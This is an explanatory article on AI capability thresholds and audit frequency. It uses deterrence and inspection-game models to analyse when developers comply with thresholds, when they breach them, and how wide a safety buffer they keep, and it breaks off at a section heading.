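# How AI developers respond to capability thresholds when audits are infrequent

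## Capability thresholds, audits and safety buffers

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model above which the company that builds it must strengthen its safeguards, report to a regulator, or halt until the safeguards exist. Some thresholds use a stand-in for ability, most often the amount of computation used in training. European and Californian law both rely on thresholds, and so do the companies' own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that developers had published. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the underlying idea an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are.

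Capability thresholds depend on someone knowing whether a model has the relevant capability. The developer usually knows best. Outsiders check only occasionally and can miss things, so a developer near a threshold has some freedom to decide how close to get.

### Three kinds of threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching the EU threshold would take about 53,000 of those chips running at full speed for a week. They estimate that this would cost roughly $7 million. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate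 the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A threshold can also refer to what the model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached it. This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the result led to a demand for stronger safeguards.

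Risk thresholds directly limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. The clearest examples come from older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might cap how much a model raises the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. AI developers have mostly not set such limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the field still expresses acceptable risk mainly through capability thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a number for severity but not for likelihood. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that both statutes define catastrophic risk by death or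 serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

In principle a risk threshold is the best of these, because the main concern is harm. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from an AI model, and a company that has to keep its estimate under a limit has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

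### Why compute is only a proxy

Compute has this modest role because it is only an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler point out that none of these correlations is perfect, so inaccuracies accumulate when compute is used to estimate risk. The correlation between ability and risk is especially weak because the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the ability and how well society can defend itself.

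The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time, by a factor of 3 to 60 every year according to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026). If a model needs 10²⁵ operations today, an equally able model would need between 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later, and would fall below the European threshold without anybody trying to evade it.

Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run. According to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning and other later improvements can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning at the time typically used only about 1% as much compute as the main run. More computation during inference, when somebody uses the model, can also raise capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a system that samples many answers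 or reasons at length, which, trained with 10²⁴ operations, might match a single-pass system trained with 10²⁶. The paper surveyed the existing compute thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference.

Regulators use compute mainly because they can measure it. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design, and using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Measurability strongly affects how a developer behaves near a threshold, because the developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold. To find out whether a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to build at least part of it and then test it, and the test may be wrong.

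### What crossing a threshold means

Most thresholds require safeguards for a capability rather than forbidding it. Koessler and colleagues describe a capability threshold as a rule under which the developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold or if adequate safety measures are in place. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain conditions for halting development, but these generally apply when the safeguards are missing or inadequate.

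In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something closer to a real limit. The industry would restrict how far AI may surpass human capabilities, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. These limits could move as safeguards improve, and so far they are only a proposal.

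A developer whose next model might reach a capability threshold has four possible responses. It can stay below the threshold, for instance by training a smaller model or stopping a run early. It can cross the threshold with or without the required safeguards in place. It can also dispute whether the model has reached the threshold.

Disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold can arise in good faith. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model that fails a test might pass with better prompting or more tools, and that a model that passes might be repeating solutions it memorised from its training data. Developers also define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity depends on what the model can do, such as automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether the model's help leads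 to additional expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model can meet the first definition without meeting the second. They add that companies often rely on private internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to settle a dispute. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines their thresholds, but it lets them choose the definitions.

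A breach is being above a threshold without the safeguards, report or permission that it requires. For example, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations crosses the EU threshold, but it is in breach only if it fails to notify the European Commission or carry out the other duties. A breach can be unintentional, because a developer may not know that its model is more capable than its tests indicated.

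The models in the following sections simplify this by treating the threshold as a ceiling, so that any AI model above it counts as a breach. This simplification fits a developer whose safeguards are not ready, or who finds them too expensive, because that developer cannot lawfully exceed the threshold. It fits much less well for a developer that has already built the safeguards and can lawfully cross the threshold by using them.

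### Evaluations and audits

Here, "evaluation" means a test that a developer runs on its own model, though some authors use the word for any measurement of a model, whoever does it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's internal process. A model moves from research in sealed-off computing environments to use by employees, and then to release, with a safety review required before each move. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so all of this checking is done within OpenAI.

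The gap between one such test and the next is the evaluation interval. Developers measure it in months or in growth of compute.

An audit is a check on whether a developer meets its obligations, done by someone outside the development team who has access to evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set a stricter standard, under which the auditor must be an independent third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. Their auditor verifies particular claims, such as a stated training-compute figure, and also judges the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Someone who can only test a public chatbot can do neither in full, because they cannot see the models that the company uses only internally or the test results it chose not to publish.

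Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to trust developers' own evaluations. Developers have a limited view of the risks their systems create for everyone else, and their desire to ship puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems before release that the developers then fixed. Those developers had let the testers in, however, whereas an auditor may be looking for a breach that the developer would rather hide.

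An accurate audit conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A yearly audit of a company that updates its models every month covers only one version.

In what follows, the developer uses frequent evaluations to learn where its model stands relative to a capability threshold, and audits determine how likely anyone else is to find out.

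### Safety buffers and early warnings

A safety buffer, written *m* in formulas, is the distance a developer keeps between a model's expected capability level and the threshold. The level is "expected" because the developer has to choose the buffer before it knows exactly how capable the model will be. An early-warning margin is how far below a threshold the developer sets its own test to raise the alarm. The two are easy to confuse, so an invented example follows.

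Suppose a rule imposes duties on any model that scores 60 or more on a 100-point test of hacking skill. A developer sets its internal alarm at 50, which gives it an early-warning margin of 10 points. When the model reaches 50 during training, staff start work on the safeguards, but training continues, and the company expects the finished model to score 57. Its safety buffer, the gap between that expected score and the threshold, is 3 points. The early-warning margin gives staff some time to prepare but doesn't limit the model's final score. If the company were worried that its test might understate the model's skill by several points, it could instead plan for a finished model at 48. The alarm would still be at 50, but the buffer would be 12 points.

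Published writing on AI policy does not always distinguish an early-warning margin from the practice of keeping models weak. The Carnegie Endowment primer uses "buffer" for an early-warning margin, in which developers bring in mitigations when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near. This makes sense because the tests generally use easier tasks than the one people fear, so a model that fails them is probably some way from the danger, while a model that passes may or may not be close. The primer also acknowledges that it will probably never be possible to rule out the capability entirely. But a generous early-warning margin in a company's policy is not evidence that the company keeps its models weak.

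### The chance that an audit finds a breach

Two things have to happen before an audit exposes a breach: the audit has to take place, and it has to find the problem. Write *q* for the chance of an audit in a given period, and *d* for the chance that the audit, if it happens, finds the breach. The detection probability is then

*p* = *q* × *d*

Suppose a developer has a 25% chance of being audited each year, and an audit detects an existing breach 60% of the time. The annual probability of detection is then *p* = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so a developer in breach has an 85% chance of going undetected that year. Perfectly accurate audits at the same frequency would raise *p* only to 0.25, while annual audits with the original accuracy would raise it to 0.6.

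In practice the two factors are partly linked. If auditors visit more often with the same staff, each visit could be shallower, which would lower *d* as *q* rises. The formula also leaves out whistleblowers, leaks and accidents, any of which can expose a breach without an audit.

A developer whose model is approaching the threshold, and who faces a 15% chance of discovery for violating the rule, has three options. It could stay well below the threshold, because its measurements are uncertain and discovery would have serious consequences. It could aim just below the threshold and get nearly all the capability that the rule allows. Or it could exceed the threshold without the required safeguards and count on the 85% chance of not being caught. Its likely choice depends first on how much it could gain by exceeding the threshold.

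## When crossing a threshold pays

A developer profits from a breach when breaking the rule earns it more than its best lawful option would. The difference is *g*. The lawful option might be a weaker model, or the same model released later with safeguards. If the safeguards for a new model would cost $40 million and delay its release by two months, *g* is $40 million plus the value of two extra months on the market. If the developer has already built the safeguards, *g* is close to zero.

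The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how an offender weighs such a gain against the risk of getting caught. His 1968 article, which a later volume reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), treats an offence as a calculation. The offender compares the profit with the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Let *p* be the detection probability and *L* everything the developer loses if someone finds the breach, including the forfeited gain. Crossing then pays when

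*g* > *pL*

With the 15% detection probability from the earlier example, a breach worth $100 million pays unless the developer would lose more than about $667 million if caught.

Only the product of *p* and *L* matters here, so a regulator could halve the number of audits, double the penalty and leave the developer's calculation unchanged. Becker suggested combining very high penalties with a low chance of being caught, because audits cost money and raising the stated penalty costs almost nothing. This would be convenient for AI regulators, whose audits need rare expertise, but *L* is capped because a company can't lose more than it has.

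### A fixed penalty creates no buffer

Suppose a developer can choose exactly how capable its next model will be, up to 10 points above the threshold. Each point above the threshold adds 10 to its profit, so the most it can gain by crossing is *g* = 100. If it is caught, it loses 500, however far above the threshold the model is.

If *p* is 0.15, the expected loss is 75, and the developer builds the strongest model it can. If *p* is 0.25, the expected loss is 125, and the developer stays at the threshold. Going one point over would earn it only 10 and carry the same expected loss. Stopping one point short would cost it 10 without reducing its expected loss, because a model exactly at the threshold is lawful. So this developer ends up either exactly at the threshold or far above it. A harsher penalty can make it stop at the threshold, but not below it.

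If the penalty grows with the size of the breach, the developer might stop two or three points above the threshold instead of ten, but it still has no reason to stop below it. Deterrence alone therefore doesn't create a safety buffer. The most important other reason for developers to leave one is that they don't know exactly how capable a model will turn out to be.

The assumption of full control fits compute thresholds best. There, Becker's reasoning predicts models just under the threshold, or well over it.

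### When the auditor also chooses

Becker's condition treats the chance of an audit as fixed. The political scientist George Tsebelis objected to this in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can reason from probabilities, because their decision doesn't affect the weather, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who have their own reasons to patrol or stay at the station. Tsebelis called confusing these two kinds of decision the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

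The inspection game describes the second situation. In each period a developer chooses whether to breach and an auditor chooses whether to audit, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. In this example, *g* = 100, *L* = 500, and an audit finds an existing breach half the time (*d* = 0.5). An audit costs the auditor 5, and catching a breach is worth 100 to it.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the auditor always audits, a breach gives the developer 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −150, so the developer complies. Each audit then finds nothing and lowers the auditor's payoff by 5, so the auditor stops. The developer can now breach without penalty, which makes an audit worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 to the auditor, so it starts auditing again.

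The only equilibrium has both sides acting unpredictably, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. The developer is indifferent when its gain equals its expected loss:

100 = *q* × 0.5 × 500, so *q* = 0.4

The auditor is indifferent when an audit's cost equals its expected reward. If *b* is the probability of a breach,

5 = *b* × 0.5 × 100, so *b* = 0.1

If the loss doubles to 1,000, the developer is indifferent at an audit chance of 0.2, half what it was before. The auditor's equation doesn't contain *L*, so the breach rate stays at 10%.

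| | *L* = 500 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit | 40% | 20% |
| Breach rate | 10% | 10% |
| Breaches per 1,000 periods | 100 | 100 |
| Breaches caught per 1,000 periods | 20 | 10 |

In the paradox of penalties, a higher penalty deters developers only at first. With fewer breaches to find, the auditor audits less often, until breaching is again as attractive as complying. The regulator saves money on audits, but breaches are as common as before and more of them go undetected.

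Less costly or more accurate audits do reduce breaches. If an audit cost 2.5 instead of 5, the breach rate would fall to 5%. Perfectly accurate audits at the original cost would have the same effect. A larger gain for the developer would lead to more audits rather than more breaches, until *g* exceeds 250 in the original example. Above that, the developer always breaches, because even the certainty of an audit can't deter it.

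Tsebelis defended the result in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) and again in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), where two more elaborate models also implied that, at equilibrium, penalties change police behaviour but not crime. In a reply also titled *Crime and Punishment* (1991), the theorists Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom agreed that the police are a strategic opponent but criticised Tsebelis's conclusions about payoffs.

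Part of the dispute is about whether real people ever reach the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaces the calculating players with simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In an infinite population, crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the equilibrium, but in a finite one, chance eventually leads everyone to one behaviour. Crime was more likely to disappear when penalties were either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and most likely to persist when they were in between.

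However, the penalty stopped mattering when there were very few inspectors compared with citizens. The result then depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime was rare at first, everybody ended up a criminal, because a small group of inspectors changes its habits quickly, and inspectors who find little crime soon give up looking.

Those simulations are hard to apply directly to AI. In them, every inspection catches the offender and nobody returns to a strategy that has died out, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers that plan ahead and employ lawyers. But in AI, too, the paradox depends on how auditors respond. An agency with a fixed inspection schedule doesn't cut back when penalties rise, so Becker's condition still applies to it. The paradox is a bigger worry where auditors decide case by case and need to find breaches to justify their cost.

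### Committing to an audit rate

A regulator can avoid the paradox by announcing an audit rate and sticking to it. Suppose the regulator in the original example commits to auditing 41% of the time. A breach is then worth 100 − 0.41 × 250 = −2.5 to the developer, so it complies. If the loss is 1,000, a rate of 21% is enough. Penalties now work as Becker expected, and the higher one achieves the same compliance with about half the audits.

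Game theorists use the term inspector leadership for cases where an inspector commits to a random pattern of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies this over many periods, with a limited number of inspections. An inspector who can commit to the right pattern does better than one who can't, and the inspected party obeys the law as long as inspections remain. An AI developer that knows the regulator has finished its last audit of the year therefore has no audit to fear until January.

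The agency will find it hard to stick to the audit rate, because when commitment works, every audit costs 5 and finds nothing. If its budget is tight, it will be tempted to skip a few. Someone else therefore has to hold it to the rate, for instance through a statute that fixes the number of audits or a lottery the agency doesn't control.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the lottery for training AI models, where one model answers questions and another flags answers it thinks are wrong. A judge examines every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. Neither model knows which answers will be sampled, so a mistake may still be exposed if the checking model stays quiet. The paper also shows that random review works only if the penalty is large enough relative to the gain from a wrong answer. It studies models in training,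 not companies, but a regulator could check its auditors in much the same way.

How auditors are paid can also undo a commitment. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled 50 AI companies racing to bring a new capability to market, watched by 50 private auditors. An auditor can invest in good tools, which lower its payoff by 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or go without and catch nobody. Companies can see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to take precautions, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart.

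Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. Companies take precautions when they face a good auditor, so a good auditor earns no bounties and has a payoff of −1, compared with 0 for a bad auditor. Over time, auditors stop investing and companies stop taking precautions. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor would still have no unsafe companies to catch.

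Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back if it misses an unsafe company. A good auditor whose companies act safely now keeps 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A bad auditor loses its payment and ends with 0. Many auditors then invest, and most of the companies that would have cut corners no longer do.

This scheme requires the government to monitor AI incidents itself so that it can discover what its auditors missed. It also assumes the government can force every company to use an auditor. The benefits were weaker in simulations with around 10 AI companies, which is closer to the real number at the frontier, than in simulations with 50.

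Bova and colleagues also simulated a single government regulator with the same 60% detection rate, which it could not lower. The regulator deterred unsafe behaviour wherever society would want that, but it also slowed companies down where the risk was small enough that society would prefer speed. Private auditors slowed companies less in these cases, because they stopped investing where they couldn't change what companies did. This advantage mattered little when the simulated harm to outsiders was large, because over-regulation was then no longer an important concern.

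### What developers infer when no auditor comes

If a regulator can't make a believable promise about its audit rate, developers have to estimate it from experience. The economist Georgy Lukyanov models this in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2026). A firm doesn't know which of two permanent types of inspector it faces. A constrained inspector lacks the means to complete many audits. A functioning inspector audits more than a constrained one even with little effort, and can audit more still by trying harder. Each period without an audit therefore makes the firm more confident that its inspector is constrained.

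In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and a functioning one at full effort audits 80% of the time. The firm initially thinks the two types are equally likely, so if it assumes a functioning inspector would make full effort, it puts the chance of an audit at 41%. A breach earns the firm 1. If the firm is audited, the breach is detected 90% of the time, and the firm then loses the gain and pays a fine of 4. A firm that considers only the current period will comply if it thinks the chance of an audit is above 1 / (0.9 × 5), or about 22%.

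After one period without an audit, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the inspector is constrained from 50% to 83%. The firm's estimate of the chance of an audit in the next period falls to 15%, and the firm breaches the threshold. After a second period without an audit, the estimate falls to 5%. The inspector may well be functioning and trying as hard as it can, but unlucky. Lukyanov calls this combination a capacity trap.

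Extra effort by a functioning inspector doesn't undo the trap, since the firm already assumes full effort. Raising the constrained inspector's rate helps more. Suppose a reform raised that rate to 10% and cut the functioning inspector's maximum to 72%. The firm's initial estimate would still be 41%, but one missed audit would lower it only to 25%, which is enough to deter the firm. A second missed audit would lower it to 15%. A regulator with modest but dependable capacity can therefore deter the firm for longer than one whose capacity might be either excellent or nearly absent.

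In Lukyanov's model, being caught in a breach ends the relationship and all later profit, so a firm that cares about its future holds out longer than these figures suggest. Lukyanov proves that however patient the firm is, it will eventually breach if enough audits in a row are missed, provided the inspector doesn't already think the firm too likely to be honest. The proof gives little idea of the timing, because it guarantees a breach only after 575 missed audits in a row for a firm that values the next period at 90% of the current one, and such a firm may breach much sooner.

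A clean audit, meaning one that finds no breaches, restores some of the deterrence because it shows that the inspector is able to complete an audit. AI regulators therefore have a reason to publish the audits they carry out as well as the penalties they impose. If they publish only penalties, a developer that sees none can't tell whether the regulator has checked everyone and found no breaches or has checked nobody.

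Two of Lukyanov's assumptions fit AI regulation badly. The first is that inspectors never change type, whereas a new agency may hire staff and improve. The second is that a firm caught in a breach loses everything. Most regulators would fine an AI developer and let it keep operating, so it has more to gain from a breach than a firm in the model does.

### Rivals and customers

When a rival crosses a threshold first, a developer's gain from following, *g*, can rise if most of the market goes to whoever has the strongest model. It can fall if the rival has already signed the customers who wanted the new capability.

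The race in Bova and colleagues' model is of the first kind, and their payoff formulas show how strong the incentive to skip precautions can be. In their main example, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If nobody is checking, two careful companies each earn 49. A careful company with a careless rival loses the race and ends with −1, but it would earn 30 if it were careless too. So once one company skips precautions, the other earns more by doing the same, even though both would earn more if neither did.

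Good auditors change that choice. If they catch careless companies 60% of the time and slow them to half the safe speed, a company facing a careless rival earns 39 by taking precautions and only 25 by skipping them. Much of the improvement comes from audits of the rival, which give the careful company a chance of winning the race. A developer's willingness to respect a threshold may therefore depend as much on whether it expects its competitors to be audited as on its own chance of being audited. Companies in this model choose only whether to take precautions, not a level of capability, so the model can't show how close to a threshold they would go.

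Customers can give a company a reason not to cross a threshold. Bova and colleagues suggest that a company may struggle to win users' trust if a competitor can show that its own evaluation was more reliable. A company whose breach became public would then lose sales as well as pay a fine.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models how far users can enforce restraint by themselves, not outside audits. Two AI agents compete for the people of a village. One tries to please whoever is asking, while the other checks each request for harm to everyone and sometimes refuses. Villagers learn about the harm from each other's stories. Under certain assumptions about how readily people listen, the cautious agent very probably takes over once enough villagers have adopted it. But this has to happen before the village's limited resources run out. The villagers may also regret the switch, because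 nobody leaves the cautious agent once it dominates, even if its idea of harm differs from theirs.

For capability thresholds, the doubtful assumption is that users can look back and recognise what went wrong. Customers can notice when a model gives bad advice, but would find it much harder to tell that a developer had skipped a safeguard against biological weapons, because the product looks the same.

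### Rules that bind only some companies

Weak rules can reduce safety even when everybody obeys them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a company builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Both spend money on safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the builder, the specialist or both.

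In the simplest version of the model, revenue is 4 times the final level of safety, and the two companies split it equally. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no rules, the builder and the specialist each add 1, for a final level of 2. Revenue is then 8, so each company receives 4, pays 1 and earns 3.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.9, which the product already exceeds. The builder can now add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The specialist still makes a small profit of 0.19, so it accepts. The builder earns 3.8 instead of 3, and the final safety level falls from 2 to 1.9.

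Setting a minimum safety level for both companies prevents this. If the builder must reach 1.2 and the specialist 2.2, the final level is 2.2. If the builder's share of revenue also rises to 51%, both companies earn slightly more than they did without rules. Each wanted the other to invest more in safety, and the rule commits both to doing so.

Laufer and colleagues assume full compliance, so their result is about which companies a rule applies to, not whether a developer obeys it. The European and Californian thresholds already impose duties on companies that build large models, which avoids the worst case. The result would matter more if a government dropped those duties and regulated only the companies that put models to use.

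### Reputation, liability and staff

A common reply is that AI developers have plenty to lose even without frequent audits. Customers, investors and governments might desert them after a scandal, and courts might hold them liable for harm. If those losses are large enough, an occasional audit may be sufficient.

The arithmetic partly supports the reply. Suppose a breach is worth 100, the detection probability is 15%, and the fine and forfeited gain come to 500. The expected loss is 75, so the breach is profitable. If exposure would also destroy future business worth 200 today, the expected loss rises to 105 and the developer complies. In Lukyanov's model, a firm may likewise obey the rule even when a single breach would be profitable. If a developer has enough to lose, even very rare detection can deter it. A developer that would lose 10,000 would give up a gain of 100 if the chance of exposure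 were only a little over 1%.

A valuable reputation gives a developer more to lose if a breach is detected, but the developer loses no customers over a breach that stays secret. If the probability of detection, *p*, is close to zero, even a very valuable reputation does little to deter a breach. A company close to bankruptcy also has less future business to protect, and may gamble on a breach that a financially secure company would refuse.

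Liability can work without any audit, because serious harm usually gets noticed. In the same example, suppose the missing safeguards add a 1% chance of an accident for which the developer would owe 5,000. That raises the expected loss from 75 to 125, which is enough to deter. But the victims have to trace the harm to the model and show that the safeguards would have prevented it. As with fines, a company also can't pay more than it owns, so one worth 5,000 has the same reason to prevent damage of 5,000 as damage of 500,000. Liability would therefore deter least, in proportion to the harm, for the largest catastrophes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

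Employees affect both sides of Becker's condition, the gain from a breach and the expected loss. Those who object to a breach may resign or refuse to work on the model, which reduces the gain even if no outsider learns of it. They may also report the breach. If audits have a 15% chance of exposing it and there is an independent 10% chance that an employee does, the overall chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 23.5%. With a loss of 500, that raises the expected loss from 75 to 117.5, enough to deter a breach worth 100. This requires no extra audits, but it works only if staff know about the breach and feel safe enough to report it.

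Together, these pressures can replace some audits, particularly for a prosperous developer with many customers and outspoken staff. They are a poor substitute when the breach involves a model the company uses only internally, or a safeguard whose absence nobody would notice until a disaster. In those cases, the developer has little to fear from customers or courts in the meantime, so the main deterrent is the chance that an auditor or employee will expose the breach.

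## How uncertainty creates a safety buffer

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can still cross it by accident. Training might produce a stronger model than planned, or users might find abilities that the developer's tests didn't detect. If the developer aims exactly at the threshold and misses equally often in both directions, half of its models will end up above it. Aiming lower creates a safety buffer that reduces this risk, but gives up capability that the rule allows. The best buffer balances the risk of crossing the threshold against the capability given up.

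### Deriving the buffer

The following mathematical model is an original illustration, not a published result. A developer aims for a capability level *m* below the threshold. The AI model's actual capability is normally distributed around *m* with standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of models land within one σ of the target. Each unit of capability is worth *b* to the developer (in the inspection game, *b* was the breach rate). The developer's safeguards aren't ready, so any model above the threshold is in breach. Someone discovers a breach with probability *p*, in which case the developer loses *L*, however far the model is above the threshold.

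Suppose the developer lowers its target slightly. It loses *b* for each unit of capability it gives up. In return, it becomes less likely to end up above the threshold and suffer the expected loss *pL*. The size of that benefit depends on how many of the possible outcomes lie right at the threshold, because those are the only ones that a small change moves from unlawful to lawful. For a normal distribution, their density is φ(*m*/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve:

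φ(*k*) = e^(−*k*²/2) / √(2π)

The developer should keep lowering its target until the capability it gives up is worth as much as the expected loss it avoids:

*b* = (*pL*/σ) × φ(*m*/σ)

Now define *R* = *pL*/(*b*σ). This ratio compares the expected loss from being above the threshold with the value of one standard deviation of capability. The condition becomes φ(*m*/σ) = 1/*R*. Substituting the formula for the bell curve, taking logarithms and solving for *m* gives the best buffer:

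*m* = σ × √(2 ln(*R*/√(2π)))

If *R* = 10, dividing by √(2π), which is about 2.51, gives 3.99. The natural logarithm of 3.99 is 1.38, twice that is 2.77, and the square root is 1.66. The developer should aim 1.66σ below the threshold, which leaves a 4.8% chance of ending up above it. If *R* = 5, the buffer falls to 1.18σ and the chance of ending up above the threshold rises to 12%.

If *R* = 2.5, there is no buffer. The ratio *R*/√(2π) is slightly less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and has no real square root. The bell curve is never high enough to make a lower target worthwhile. Each step down loses more in capability than it saves in expected penalties, so the developer aims as high as it can.

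### Comparing the buffer with deliberate crossing

Even when the formula gives a buffer, the developer might do better by ignoring the threshold. Far above the threshold, extra capability continues to add profit but does not increase a fixed penalty. The buffer is better than any nearby target, but the developer still has to compare it with the strongest model it could build.

At *R* = 10, a developer that keeps the buffer gives up 1.66σ of capability. It also faces a 4.8% chance of an expected loss equivalent to 10σ, which adds 0.48σ, for a total of 2.14σ. A developer that goes far above the threshold takes on almost the whole 10σ expected loss but keeps the extra capability. Keeping the buffer is therefore better only if the developer could exceed the threshold by less than about 10 − 2.14 = 7.9σ. At *R* = 5, the same calculation gives a limit of 3.2σ.

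If the developer had perfect control over capability, Becker's condition would put these limits at 10σ and 5σ. Uncertainty lowers them because it makes obeying the rule less attractive. An obedient developer has to give up some capability that the rule allows and still sometimes breaks the rule by accident.

### Too much uncertainty removes the buffer

σ appears twice in the formula because a larger σ makes each standard deviation of buffer wider but also lowers *R*, the number of standard deviations the developer keeps. The example from the previous section shows how these effects combine. Each point of capability earned the developer 10, a detected breach cost 500, and *p* was 0.25. The expected loss was therefore 125, equal to the earnings from 12.5 points of capability.

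| Standard deviation σ | Best buffer below the threshold | Chance of ending up above it | Crossing pays if the developer can aim higher than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.8 points | 4% | 10.3 points above |
| 2 points | 2.7 points | 9% | 8.7 points above |
| 3 points | 3.0 points | 16% | 7.4 points above |
| 4 points | 2.7 points | 25% | 5.7 points above |
| 5 points | None | – | Always pays |

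The buffer grows until σ reaches about 3 points, when the buffer is one standard deviation wide. After that it shrinks, because outcomes are so spread out that lowering the target by a point hardly changes the chance of a breach.

The last column matters more for this developer, which could build a model 10 points above the threshold. With perfect control, it obeys the rule exactly. With σ at 1 point, it still obeys and keeps a small buffer, but only just, since crossing would be worthwhile if it could reach 10.3 points above the threshold. With σ at 2 points, it abandons the buffer and deliberately builds the strongest model it can, far above the threshold.

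Better tests therefore have different effects on different developers. A developer with a σ of 1 point would respond to a more accurate test by moving closer to the threshold. Its chance of an accidental breach would also fall, so this isn't necessarily bad. A developer with a σ of 5 points might start keeping a buffer. A regulator that can't improve the tests can raise the expected penalty instead. The developer keeps the same number of standard deviations below the threshold if *pL* doubles whenever σ doubles.

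### Penalties that grow with the excess

Suppose that the penalty is proportional to how far the model exceeds the threshold. Each unit of excess costs the developer *c* if someone finds the breach, so the expected marginal penalty is *pc*. Lowering the target by one unit saves *pc* if the model ends up above the threshold and nothing if it ends up below. The developer's best target is where

chance of ending up above the threshold = *b*/(*pc*)

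If the expected marginal penalty is 10 times *b*, the developer accepts a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, which requires a buffer of 1.28σ. If it is 5 times *b*, the developer accepts a 20% chance and keeps a buffer of 0.84σ.

| Ratio | Buffer with a fixed penalty (ratio is *pL*/(*b*σ)) | Buffer with a proportional penalty (ratio is *pc*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66σ | 1.28σ |
| 5 | 1.18σ | 0.84σ |
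| 2.5 | None | 0.25σ |

The table shows how the developer responds as enforcement weakens. It doesn't show which kind of penalty is stricter, because the two ratios measure different things. With a proportional penalty, the buffer shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at a ratio of 2. Between 2 and 1, the developer aims a little above the threshold. It builds its strongest possible model only at a ratio of 1 or less.

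A proportional penalty also avoids the problem of too much uncertainty. Its ratio doesn't contain σ, so a developer whose uncertainty doubles keeps a buffer twice as wide. As long as the ratio is above 1, deliberately going far over the threshold is never worthwhile, because each extra unit adds more to the expected penalty than to profit.

It is hard to measure how far a model exceeds a capability threshold. A regulator can say that a model used twice the permitted training compute, but it would struggle to say that a model is twice as good at hacking as the rule allows. Real losses probably combine a fixed penalty with one that grows with the size of the breach. A developer might lose customers as soon as a breach becomes public, whatever its size, while a court might set a higher fine for a larger one.

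### Where the uncertainty comes from in AI

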